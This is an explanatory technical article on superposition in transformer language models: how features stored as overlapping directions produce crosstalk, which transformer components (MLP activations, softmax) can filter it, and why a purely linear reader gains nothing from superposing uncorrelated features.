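# Linear pathways in transformers and the readout of superposed features

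## Features as directions, superposition and crosstalk

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input whose strength the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Superposition matters for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, because they seem to handle far more concepts than any one of their internal vectors has dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, the directions that represent them must overlap, so a measurement of one feature picks up traces of others. These traces are called crosstalk, or "interference" in much of the literature.

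### Activation vectors and feature directions

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of d numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. The list at any stage is called an activation vector. It can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and most of the theory concerns the directions of these arrows.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature has a direction of its own. When feature j is active with strength zⱼ, the network adds zⱼ copies of a fixed vector aⱼ, the feature's representation vector, to the activation vector h. With m features in all,

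h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah says linearity requires only that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature contributes a longer copy of the same vector. The features themselves need not be simple. Whether a text is sarcastic, for example, may depend on its words in a very complicated way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from feature strengths to the activation vector is linear.

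The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". It is less clear how far this generalises. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on an early test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey lists many features of language models that behave like directions, including sentiment, political perspective and the latitude of places. It also lists exceptions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem, which lie along a spiral. The formula for h is therefore an assumption that fits many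 features and fails for some, and the algebra of crosstalk has the same limit.

Most features are absent from most inputs, a property called sparsity. A paragraph about dogs, for example, activates no features related to tax law. The number of features active at once, denoted k, is usually a tiny fraction of m. As an extreme case, Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about minor public figures who presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million.

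### Reading a feature back

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length 1 it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. To estimate the strength of feature i, choose a readout vector bᵢ and take its dot product with h. The dot product distributes over addition, so substituting the formula for h gives

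bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum, over all j ≠ i, of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

The first term is the signal, and the remaining terms are crosstalk. If bᵢ is scaled so that bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the signal equals zᵢ. Inactive features have zⱼ = 0, so only other features present in the same text contribute crosstalk. Each can raise or lower the reading, depending on the sign of bᵢ · aⱼ. A neuron in the next layer begins with this same calculation, with its incoming weights as the readout vector.

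For example, with d = 2, let the vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Suppose each representation vector is also used as the readout vector for its feature. A text about a cat, with nothing happy in it, gives h = (1, 0). The readout for "cat" is 1, which is correct, but the readout for "happy" is 0.6, which is entirely crosstalk. A text about a happy cat gives h = (1.6, 0.8), and both readouts are 1.6 when they should be 1.

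Better readout vectors remove this error completely. The vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to "happy" and still has a dot product of 1 with "cat", while (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to "cat" and has a dot product of 1 with "happy". Both readouts are now exactly 1 on the happy-cat text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the same pair of features in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show that accurate reading requires each readout vector to be close to orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors. The representation vectors may overlap among themselves. The drawback is that the new readout vectors have length 1.25, and a longer readout vector magnifies any noise in h.

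Crosstalk can help when two features tend to occur together, because a trace of one is evidence for the other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the presence of "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the representations of the twelve months formed a circle. Crosstalk is usually treated as noise, which fits features that are sparse and roughly independent, but many features of real text are correlated.

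### Why overlap is unavoidable, and why it can be small

The repair in the plane worked because there were two features and two dimensions. If we add a third feature, "question", with the vector (0, 1), the readouts for a plain question are −0.75 for "cat" and 1.25 for "happy", when both should be 0. No adjustment to the readout vectors can remove all the crosstalk, because each one would have to be orthogonal to the other two features, and in a plane only the zero vector is orthogonal to two different directions.

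The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. The products bᵢ · aⱼ form a table with m rows and m columns. Reading every feature perfectly requires ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which would make all m rows linearly independent. But each entry is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors, so at most d rows can be independent. If m exceeds d and the features can vary freely, some readings must therefore be wrong.

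How wrong a readout is depends on how well the feature directions spread out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite the Welch bound, a classical result that among m vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of size at least √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))). For three vectors in a plane the bound is 0.5, and three arrows 120 degrees apart achieve it. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03. Unlike a plane, a high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions.

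A random construction shows how many nearly orthogonal vectors can fit in d dimensions. It sets each entry of each vector to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d, which largely cancel. Garg and colleagues give the standard estimate that a given pair overlaps by more than μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 4,096 and a permitted overlap of 0.1, summing this bound over all pairs guarantees a set of about 28,000 vectors. Doubling d to 8,192 raises the guarantee to more than 700 million. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d, even though at most d directions can be exactly orthogonal.

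Small overlaps can add up. If ten other features are active at full strength and each overlaps the readout vector by 0.1 with the same sign, the crosstalk reaches 1, as large as a full-strength signal. Sparsity matters so much because crosstalk depends far more on k, the number of features active at once, than on m, the number the network could represent.

### Storing linearly and reading linearly

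The term "linear representation hypothesis" often covers both a claim about storage, that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed representation vectors, and a claim about access, that a single dot product recovers each feature. Elhage and colleagues move from the first claim to the second when they list "linearly accessible" features among the benefits of linear representations, arguing that a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in one step.

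Garg and colleagues distinguish linear storage from linear accessibility. Linear storage means that h obeys the sum formula. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a single readout vector bᵢ whose reading stays within some tolerance ε of the feature's true strength zᵢ, |bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε, for every input in a stated set, such as all inputs with at most k active features. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear storage for the same features. Olah had already suggested that near-linear readability could be a separate criterion, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition.

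Features can be stored linearly even when linear access to them fails. The simplest nonlinear reader, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), helps show how. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks usually add a constant, the bias, to a reading before applying the ReLU.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two features in one dimension. The representation vectors are the numbers 1 and −1, so h = z₁ − z₂, and each feature is either 0 or 1, independently active with probability p. Although the features are stored linearly, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either one, however rare they are. A nonlinear readout can instead estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). When only the first is active, h = 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which are correct. Errors occur only when both features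 are active and cancel out. At p = 0.01 that happens in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, and the ReLU readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature.

The ReLU here filters out negative crosstalk, and a negative bias can also remove small positive crosstalk. For example, five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle each have a dot product of about 0.31 with their neighbours. A bias of −0.31 cancels a neighbour's contribution, but it also reduces a correct reading of 1 to 0.69. Some information is lost to any readout. If the three features of the 120-degree arrangement are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

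Researchers test linear access with a linear probe, a linear function fitted to a network's activations to predict a chosen property, usually with a threshold to give a yes or no. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because they take readings without affecting its training. In one image classifier, the error of probes predicting the picture's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they tested. No layer can add information about the picture that the input lacked, so the error fell because later layers put the existing information into a form that a linear function can use, which is what a probe measures.

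A probe's score also depends on which feature the researcher trains it to detect. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for "my disc" and "your disc", trained on the same kind of activations, reached 99%.

### Origins of the idea

The earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). In it, Arora, Li and colleagues studied the embeddings of ambiguous words such as "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, they proved that such a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors its senses would have as separate words, weighted by how often each sense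 occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new embeddings. With up to 1,000 merged pairs, the vectors from one embedding method had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted vectors, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, the average was 0.77.

Arora and colleagues recovered the word senses with sparse coding, an optimisation procedure that searches for a small set of directions, about 2,000 in their case, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each word's vector. Dot products alone were not enough, so recovery was nonlinear even though the vectors in this early work stored the senses approximately linearly.

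Researchers who examined individual neurons kept finding some that responded to several unrelated things. Superposition offered an explanation, since features that outnumber neurons cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues then demonstrated superposition in small networks with known features, where it appeared with a ReLU at the output and disappeared without one. Their paper also popularized the term "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

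Relying on a ReLU to filter out crosstalk is a problem in transformers, where long stretches of the computation consist only of matrix products and additions, which cannot filter it. If a matrix M turns h into Mh, then reading Mh with a vector b gives the same number as reading h with the vector Mᵀb, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. So if no linear readout of h can avoid some crosstalk, no linear readout of Mh can avoid it either. If the linear parts of a transformer only pass crosstalk on, why is superposition useful?

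## Which parts of a transformer are linear

Removing crosstalk while keeping the features that cause it requires a nonlinear step, so the value of superposition depends on where a transformer has nonlinear steps. The model updates each token's vector in a stack of blocks, then turns it into a score for every possible next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately.

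A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for every number c. A linear function transforms each feature vector in a sum independently and adds the results. If it erases a direction, it does so on every input, and any feature that relied on that direction also loses its signal. Adding a fixed bias does not make the erasure selective, since it shifts the output by the same amount on every input.

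### Addition in the residual stream

The embedding step looks up one learned vector for each token. That is a linear operation, the same as multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 in the token's place. From then on, each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After L blocks, the vector at a given token is

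h = e + (attn₁ + mlp₁) + (attn₂ + mlp₂) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L)

where e is the embedding and the other terms are the vectors that the attention and MLP layers of each block added at that token.

Suppose an early layer has written feature i into the stream, and a later layer adds a vector u. The reading for feature i changes from bᵢ · h to

bᵢ · (h + u) = bᵢ · h + bᵢ · u

The old reading survives in full, crosstalk included. The new term is further crosstalk unless u itself carries feature i.

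A later layer can cancel an earlier feature by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads mostly attend to the current token and write back something like the negative of what they read. The layer has to compute this negative itself, since the addition only adds the layer's output to what is already there.

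The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every stream dimension, so halfway through a 50-block transformer, 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it.

Some recent models replace the plain sum. In a design called Attention Residuals, each layer receives a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, with weights that depend on the token. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) motivates the design by noting that in a plain sum, the features from layer 3 are still present at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot select layer 3's output separately. In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1) assigns one weight to each earlier output. Each weight multiplies a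 whole output, so it scales the features in that output and the crosstalk among them equally. But the weights can reduce one layer's output relative to another's, which also reduces the crosstalk that its features cause outside that output. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that needs fewer resources, which keeps plain addition within groups of four transformer blocks and applies the weights between groups.

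### The two halves of attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some tokens to others. A head multiplies the vector xⱼ at each token j by a matrix W_V to get a shorter "value" vector, takes a weighted average of the values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_O. Its output at token i is

the sum, over all tokens j, of Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

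The weights Aᵢⱼ make up the attention pattern, which determines how much token i takes from token j. When the pattern is held fixed, the rest of the formula is linear. A feature with representation vector a at token j arrives at token i as Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V a, along with its crosstalk.

This path can even make crosstalk worse. Averaging over tokens merges features from different parts of the text into one vector, which raises k, the number of features active at once. Value vectors often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream can have thousands, so the product W_O W_V drops most of the stream's directions. Features that barely overlapped in the stream may overlap heavily in the directions that remain.

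The attention pattern comes from a different calculation. The head uses two more matrices to turn xᵢ into a "query" and xⱼ into a "key", and the dot product of the two is the score for the pair of tokens:

score = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The attention score between tokens i and j is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either token's vector when the other is fixed. If each token has k active features, the score expands into k² terms, one for each pairing of a feature at i with a feature at j. With 20 features at each token, there are 400 terms. If the head's function depends on just one pairing, the other 399 are crosstalk, which the product does not remove.

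A softmax then converts the scores into the attention pattern by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If two tokens score 8 and 0, the lower one gets 0.03% of the weight, and crosstalk that raises its score to 1 increases that share only to 0.09%. If the two scores were equal, the same error of 1 would change an even split into 73% and 27%. Softmax therefore filters out crosstalk in the scores when one token scores much higher than the rest, but not when the top scores are close. In both cases, the vectors that the head copies from the tokens keep all their crosstalk.

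Some newer models add a nonlinear step to the value-output path. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better performance from gates between W_V and W_O, and attributes the gain partly to the nonlinearity they introduce. The most effective gates also made the attention output sparse in an input-dependent pattern. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with such a gate, which multiplies each entry of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. Because the gates depend on the input, the value-output path of these models is linear only if the gates are held fixed. A gate close to 0 could also suppress crosstalk in its entry.

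### Filtering in the MLP

The MLP layer applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function to each entry separately, then another matrix:

mlp(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each row of W_in is one neuron's readout vector. The function σ is often a ReLU or a GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that can output slightly negative values. Each column of W_out is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Many current models use a gated version, in which each neuron takes two linear readings, applies σ to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

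*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "Eiffel" followed by "Tower" to illustrate how a neuron can combine two features. If the neuron adds the readings for the two words and applies a ReLU with a bias of −1, then without crosstalk it outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is. If "Eiffel" appears alone and crosstalk puts the reading for "Tower" at 0.2, the neuron wrongly outputs 0.2. A bias of −1.3 removes this error but lowers the correct output to 0.7, which larger output weights can make up for.

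A neuron can filter some kinds of crosstalk better than others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where a present feature disturbs the reading of an absent one, from simultaneous interference, where both features are present and each distorts the other's reading. In the earlier example, the "cat" and "happy" vectors overlap by 0.6. When each vector serves as its own readout, a bias of −0.6 and a ReLU turn the false "happy" reading on a plain cat text into 0. But the "cat" reading is now 0.4 on a plain cat text and 1 on a happy-cat text. The bias subtracts the same amount from both "cat" readings, so it cannot correct an error that occurs only on the happy-cat text.

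This asymmetry favours rare features. If independent features are each active with probability p, the benefit of representing one more is roughly proportional to p. A neuron can filter out crosstalk into absent features, whose frequency is also roughly proportional to p. Crosstalk between two present features is harder to remove, but its frequency is proportional to p², so it becomes unimportant relative to the benefit as features get rarer.

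The matrix W_out then writes the neurons' outputs back into the same residual stream, where their directions overlap again. Whether the filtering in each block removes crosstalk as fast as it is added depends on how errors build up across blocks.

### Normalisation

Before each layer reads from the residual stream, most transformers normalise the vector, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, to keep its size in a steady range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. RMSNorm omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, because those steps are the same on every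 input. The division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the vector.

Even so, the division does not filter. If s is the divisor, then

bᵢ · (h/s) = (signal + crosstalk) / s

and both parts shrink or grow by the same factor. On the plain cat text, RMSNorm divides the vector by about 0.71, so the earlier readings of 1 for "cat" and 0.6 for "happy" become 1.41 and 0.85, and their ratio is still 0.6. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes the same point about RMSNorm in simulations of superposed features.

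Normalisation can still affect what a later neuron filters out. If the k active features are equally strong and nearly orthogonal, the length of h grows with √k, so quadrupling k halves every normalised reading. The neuron's bias stays the same, so crosstalk that would have passed its threshold may now fall short, and so may a weak signal. The neuron does the filtering, and normalisation only changes how large the original reading must be to pass the threshold.

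GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, can work without normalisation, which suggests that normalisation does no essential filtering. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of the model by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so they removed them one by one and trained briefly after each removal. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with a loss (prediction error) of 2.505 on its validation text, against 2.480 for a copy that kept its LayerNorms and had the same extra training. It also became far too confident on a few sequences with unusual characters. Longer training did not close the gap in loss, which suggests that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit.

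Later work got an even closer match in models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisation steps in a model and folded them into the weights, raising the loss by only 0.0087. According to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), the final normalisation is the hardest to remove because it fixes the scale of the output. Without it, training can reduce the loss just by making the scores larger. These models are small by current standards, and the additional training may have let other parts compensate. But the results fit the algebra, since the models lost a control on scale.

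LayerNorm's division matters to researchers who want to split a model's output into contributions from its components. A common method treats the divisor as a constant and computes each component's effect on a token's score. In the smallest original GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues found that these estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the average true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the path from each head to the output was fully linear.

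### The unembedding and a summary of the components

After the last block and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix maps the resulting vector h to one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit for token t is uₜ · h, where uₜ is the matrix's row for that token, so the rows of the unembedding are readout vectors. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities and reduces the effect of crosstalk on tokens with low scores.

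The unembedding is sensitive to only a small part of the residual stream. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) examined eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with a one-token answer, the variation most closely tied to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. The remaining directions had little direct influence on the next token, but disturbing them damaged the output. Much of what the stream carries is therefore useful to later layers or later tokens, and crosstalk in those directions has little direct effect on the current prediction.

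| Component | Linear? | Can it remove crosstalk? |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Yes | No |
| Addition to the residual stream | Yes | No |
| Attention, value-output path with the pattern fixed | Yes | No |
| Attention, query-key scores | Bilinear | No |
| Attention, softmax | No | Only from the choice of tokens |
| Weights into MLP neurons | Yes, plus a bias | No |
| Activation function of MLP neurons | No | Yes, mainly from absent features |
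| Weights out of MLP neurons | Yes, plus a bias | No |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | No | No |
| Unembedding | Yes | No |

The table describes the standard design, which has no attention gates and no weighted sums over depth. A "no" for a linear component means that the component cannot remove crosstalk while keeping all the features.

### Channels, readers and two kinds of superposition

Some of these vectors are channels that carry features between parts of the model, such as the residual stream and the queries, keys and values inside an attention head. Readers are the weights that take dot products with a channel. They include the input weights of neurons, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the unembedding.

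Whether a model can tolerate crosstalk when it reads a feature from the residual stream depends on the operation that follows the read. An activation function follows a neuron's input weights, and a dot product and softmax follow the queries and keys. In the standard design, no filter follows the value matrix, so its output is added to the residual stream at another token unfiltered, and any filtering has to happen there.

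Researchers also use their own tools to read features, including linear probes and nonlinear tools such as sparse autoencoders, which normally apply a ReLU or similar function to their readings. These tools need not use the same readout vectors as the model, and their errors don't affect the model's output. When a probe fails because of crosstalk, the model's own neurons may still succeed, since a neuron may read a different combination of features and then filter it.

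Superposition in a channel is a different problem from superposition among neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call superposition in the residual stream, queries, keys and values representational, or "bottleneck", superposition. The model has already computed the features and compresses them into fewer dimensions so that a later part can recover them. Dot products between vectors then give the crosstalk, as in the formulas above.

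Superposition among neurons is computational, meaning that a layer computes more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps compute several. The nonlinearity acts on the mixture of features, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the resulting interference larger and less well understood. One reason they give for expecting this kind of superposition is that GPT-3 probably knows of more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). They also found signs of it in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons in early layers each responded to many unrelated word sequences, and a phrase such as "social security" corresponded to a combination of these neurons.

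The two cases also differ in whether the architecture gives individual coordinates a special role. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues observe that one can multiply an embedding by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates of such a channel have no special role. Neurons' coordinates do, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values just after a nonlinearity. These values are also a natural place for probes, because the model combines them linearly when it writes to the residual stream.

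### Virtual weights

Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, any earlier component has a direct linear connection to any later one. Suppose that a neuron in layer 3 adds the vector w_out, scaled by its activation, to the stream, and that a neuron in layer 30 has incoming weights w_in. Ignoring normalisation, each unit of activation in the earlier neuron changes the input of the later one by w_in · w_out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. It acts like an ordinary weight between neighbouring layers, although the model does not store it. The product of the later layer's input matrix and the earlier layer's output matrix contains all the virtual weights between the two layers.

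Virtual weights can also pass through attention. If a head copies from one token to another, the connection becomes w_in · (W_O W_V w_out), multiplied by the attention weight between the tokens. The simplest path goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding, and the product of those two matrices scores each next token from the current token alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues suggest that this path helps the model predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

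Superposition also affects virtual weights. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons in each layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Two of its layers have about 268 million virtual weights between them, but the matrices that determine these weights contain half as many numbers, and the same matrices also connect each layer to every other. The virtual weights cannot all vary independently, so two neurons with unrelated functions usually have some connection, just as two features in superposition usually have some overlap. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

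In a transformer with one block and no normalisation, one can write out every such connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, after replacing the MLP's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable features. The connections fall into six families, of which five are linear and the sixth is the bilinear query-key calculation. Writing them all out turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

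A virtual weight measures only a direct effect. The layers in between may read the same signal and strengthen, alter or cancel it. In a model with normalisation, the virtual weight also varies by a scale factor from one input to the next.

### How linear trained blocks are

A component with a nonlinear function may still behave almost linearly on real text, for example if most of its neurons stay in a range where the function is nearly straight. Several groups have measured this, and their results vary widely depending on what they held fixed and what they counted.

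For any single input, a large model can be exactly linear if selected input-dependent terms are treated as constants. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to obtain a matrix that reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models to about one part in a million. The matrix is valid only for that input. Since filtering means treating different inputs differently, the match doesn't show whether a model filters.

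A stricter test is whether one matrix works on all inputs. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported a linearity score of 0.99 out of 1 between the residual stream before and after a block. The score fell sharply when they scored only the vector the block added. One block changes the stream little, and that alone can produce a high score. If the added vector is one tenth as long as the stream, predicting no change gives a squared error of only about 1%, even if the added vector is unpredictable.

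In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to only the part that each block adds to its input. The best map explained about 95% of the variation (an R² of 0.95) throughout GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, R² rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing the last block with a linear map raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in succession raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs of the blocks after it. The maps matched the blocks' behavior on their usual inputs, so a high R² does not show that a block is linear.

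Taken alone, MLP layers vary widely in how linear they are. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) computed the best linear map for every MLP in three small models and scored it on held-out text. In GPT-2, R² was 0.996 for the third MLP and 0.22 for the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its most and least linear layers are in different places. Replacing the second MLP with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. How much nonlinearity a layer uses therefore depends on training, not just on the activation function.

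Whipp's low scores for GPT-2 do not necessarily contradict Salfati's 0.95. Salfati's blocks include attention, and that fit was scored on the same text used to find the map, which inflates the score. R² also gives most weight to directions with large variation, so a map can have a high R² and still miss most of what matters for prediction. Salfati found that 8 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's stream held about 95% of the variation in the middle blocks, but keeping only those 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

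The effect on predictions is a better guide. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with a linear map in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In the largest Pythia model, replacing the MLP in any one of nine consecutive middle layers raised perplexity by less than 4%, while replacing the one in the first layer raised it by 513%. Most MLP computations were nearly linear, but the nonlinearity mattered a great deal in a small minority of cases, which depended on context. A list of tokens for which the nonlinearity seemed to matter in one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless for predicting which tokens it mattered for in another.

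One would expect this skewed pattern if part of the nonlinearity filters crosstalk between rare features, because those features have very little weight in an average over ordinary text. The pattern would also arise if the neurons were detecting rare combinations of words, which is nonlinear with or without crosstalk. When only one layer is replaced, the others can also still filter. The model may therefore need filtering even if replacing a layer barely reduces average performance, and a large drop in performance could come from losing some other computation.

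## Why superposition gains nothing under a purely linear reader

Linear steps cannot filter out crosstalk, so superposition helps a linear reader only if the information from the extra features outweighs the crosstalk they add. This never happens when the features are uncorrelated. However the network arranges their representation vectors in a d-dimensional activation space, a linear reader's total error is at least as large as if the network stored the d most valuable features perfectly and ignored the rest.

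### The rank argument

Suppose the m feature strengths zᵢ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance s, so zᵢzⱼ averages to zero for any two different features. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors, so that h = Az, and let B be the matrix whose rows are the readout vectors. The readings are then Pz, where P = BA is an m-by-m matrix with entries Pᵢⱼ = bᵢ · aⱼ. The diagonal entries of P carry the signal, and the others carry the crosstalk.

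The error in the reading of feature i is

(1 − Pᵢᵢ)zᵢ − the sum, over all j ≠ i, of Pᵢⱼzⱼ

When this is squared and averaged, the products of different strengths vanish and each zⱼ² becomes s. Adding up over all features gives

expected squared error = s‖I − P‖²

where I is the identity matrix and ‖I − P‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries of I − P.

Since h has only d entries, P has rank at most d. There are therefore at least m − d orthogonal unit vectors u with Pu = 0, each a combination of features that has no effect on the readings. For each of them, (I − P)u = u, which has length 1. The squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared lengths of (I − P)u over any complete set of m orthogonal unit vectors, so it is at least m − d. Hence

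expected squared error ≥ s(m − d)

Shi and colleagues state the same bound. Reading all m features as zero gives a total error of sm, and a linear reader of d dimensions can reduce that error by at most sd. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it leaves at least 90% of the variance unexplained.

Real features rarely have mean zero, since most are either absent or positive. A reader with a bias can correct for this. As Prieto and colleagues note, a linear network with the best bias works with each feature's deviation from its mean, so s becomes the variance around that mean.

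The bound also holds regardless of how the features got into h, even if nonlinear layers wrote them, as MLP layers do in a transformer. This is because the readings of a linear reader always lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of strengths. In the m − d directions perpendicular to it, the readings stay constant while the features vary with variance s.

### Why sparsity does not help

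The bound does not contain k or the probability that a feature is active. A linear reader's expected squared error depends only on the means, variances and correlations of the features. For example, suppose one feature is +1 or −1 on every input, and another is +10 or −10 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, with either sign equally likely in both cases. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so swapping one for the other does not change the expected error of any linear reader.

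The bound holds even if no two features are ever active together. Suppose each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random and with a random sign, so the features are uncorrelated. The active feature still causes false readings for absent ones, and a linear reader cannot suppress these without also weakening the true readings.

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, proved a related result for a nonlinear encoder that keeps only the signs of its d outputs. Their features are usually zero and otherwise normally distributed, scaled to variance 1. When m and d are large, gradient descent with a linear decoder reaches an error of 1 − (2/π)(d/m) per feature, the same as for data with no sparsity. They also proved that applying a suitable nonlinear function to each of the decoder's outputs reduces the error.

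### Overlapping or dropping features

A linear reader reaches the bound when P is an orthogonal projection of rank d, which leaves d dimensions of the feature space unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The error on feature i is then s(1 − Pᵢᵢ). The diagonal entries of P add up to d, so in effect d units of accuracy are divided among m features. The total error is the same whether d features get one unit each and the others get none, or all m features overlap and get d/m of a unit each.

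Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is never optimal in a linear model. For equal features, superposition can do as well as dropping features but never better, so the claim holds only if "never optimal" means "never strictly better."

The tie depends on using good readout vectors. If the representation vectors span all d dimensions, the best readout vectors always achieve an error of s(m − d). Shi and colleagues show that if each unit-length representation vector serves as its own readout, the error is at least s·m(m − d)/d. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this lower bound is 90,000s, nine times the error from reading every feature as zero. When the vectors are spread out as evenly as possible, the best linear reader uses the same readout vectors at a tenth of their length, which reduces the error to 9,000s but also reduces the readout of a present feature to about a tenth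 of its strength.

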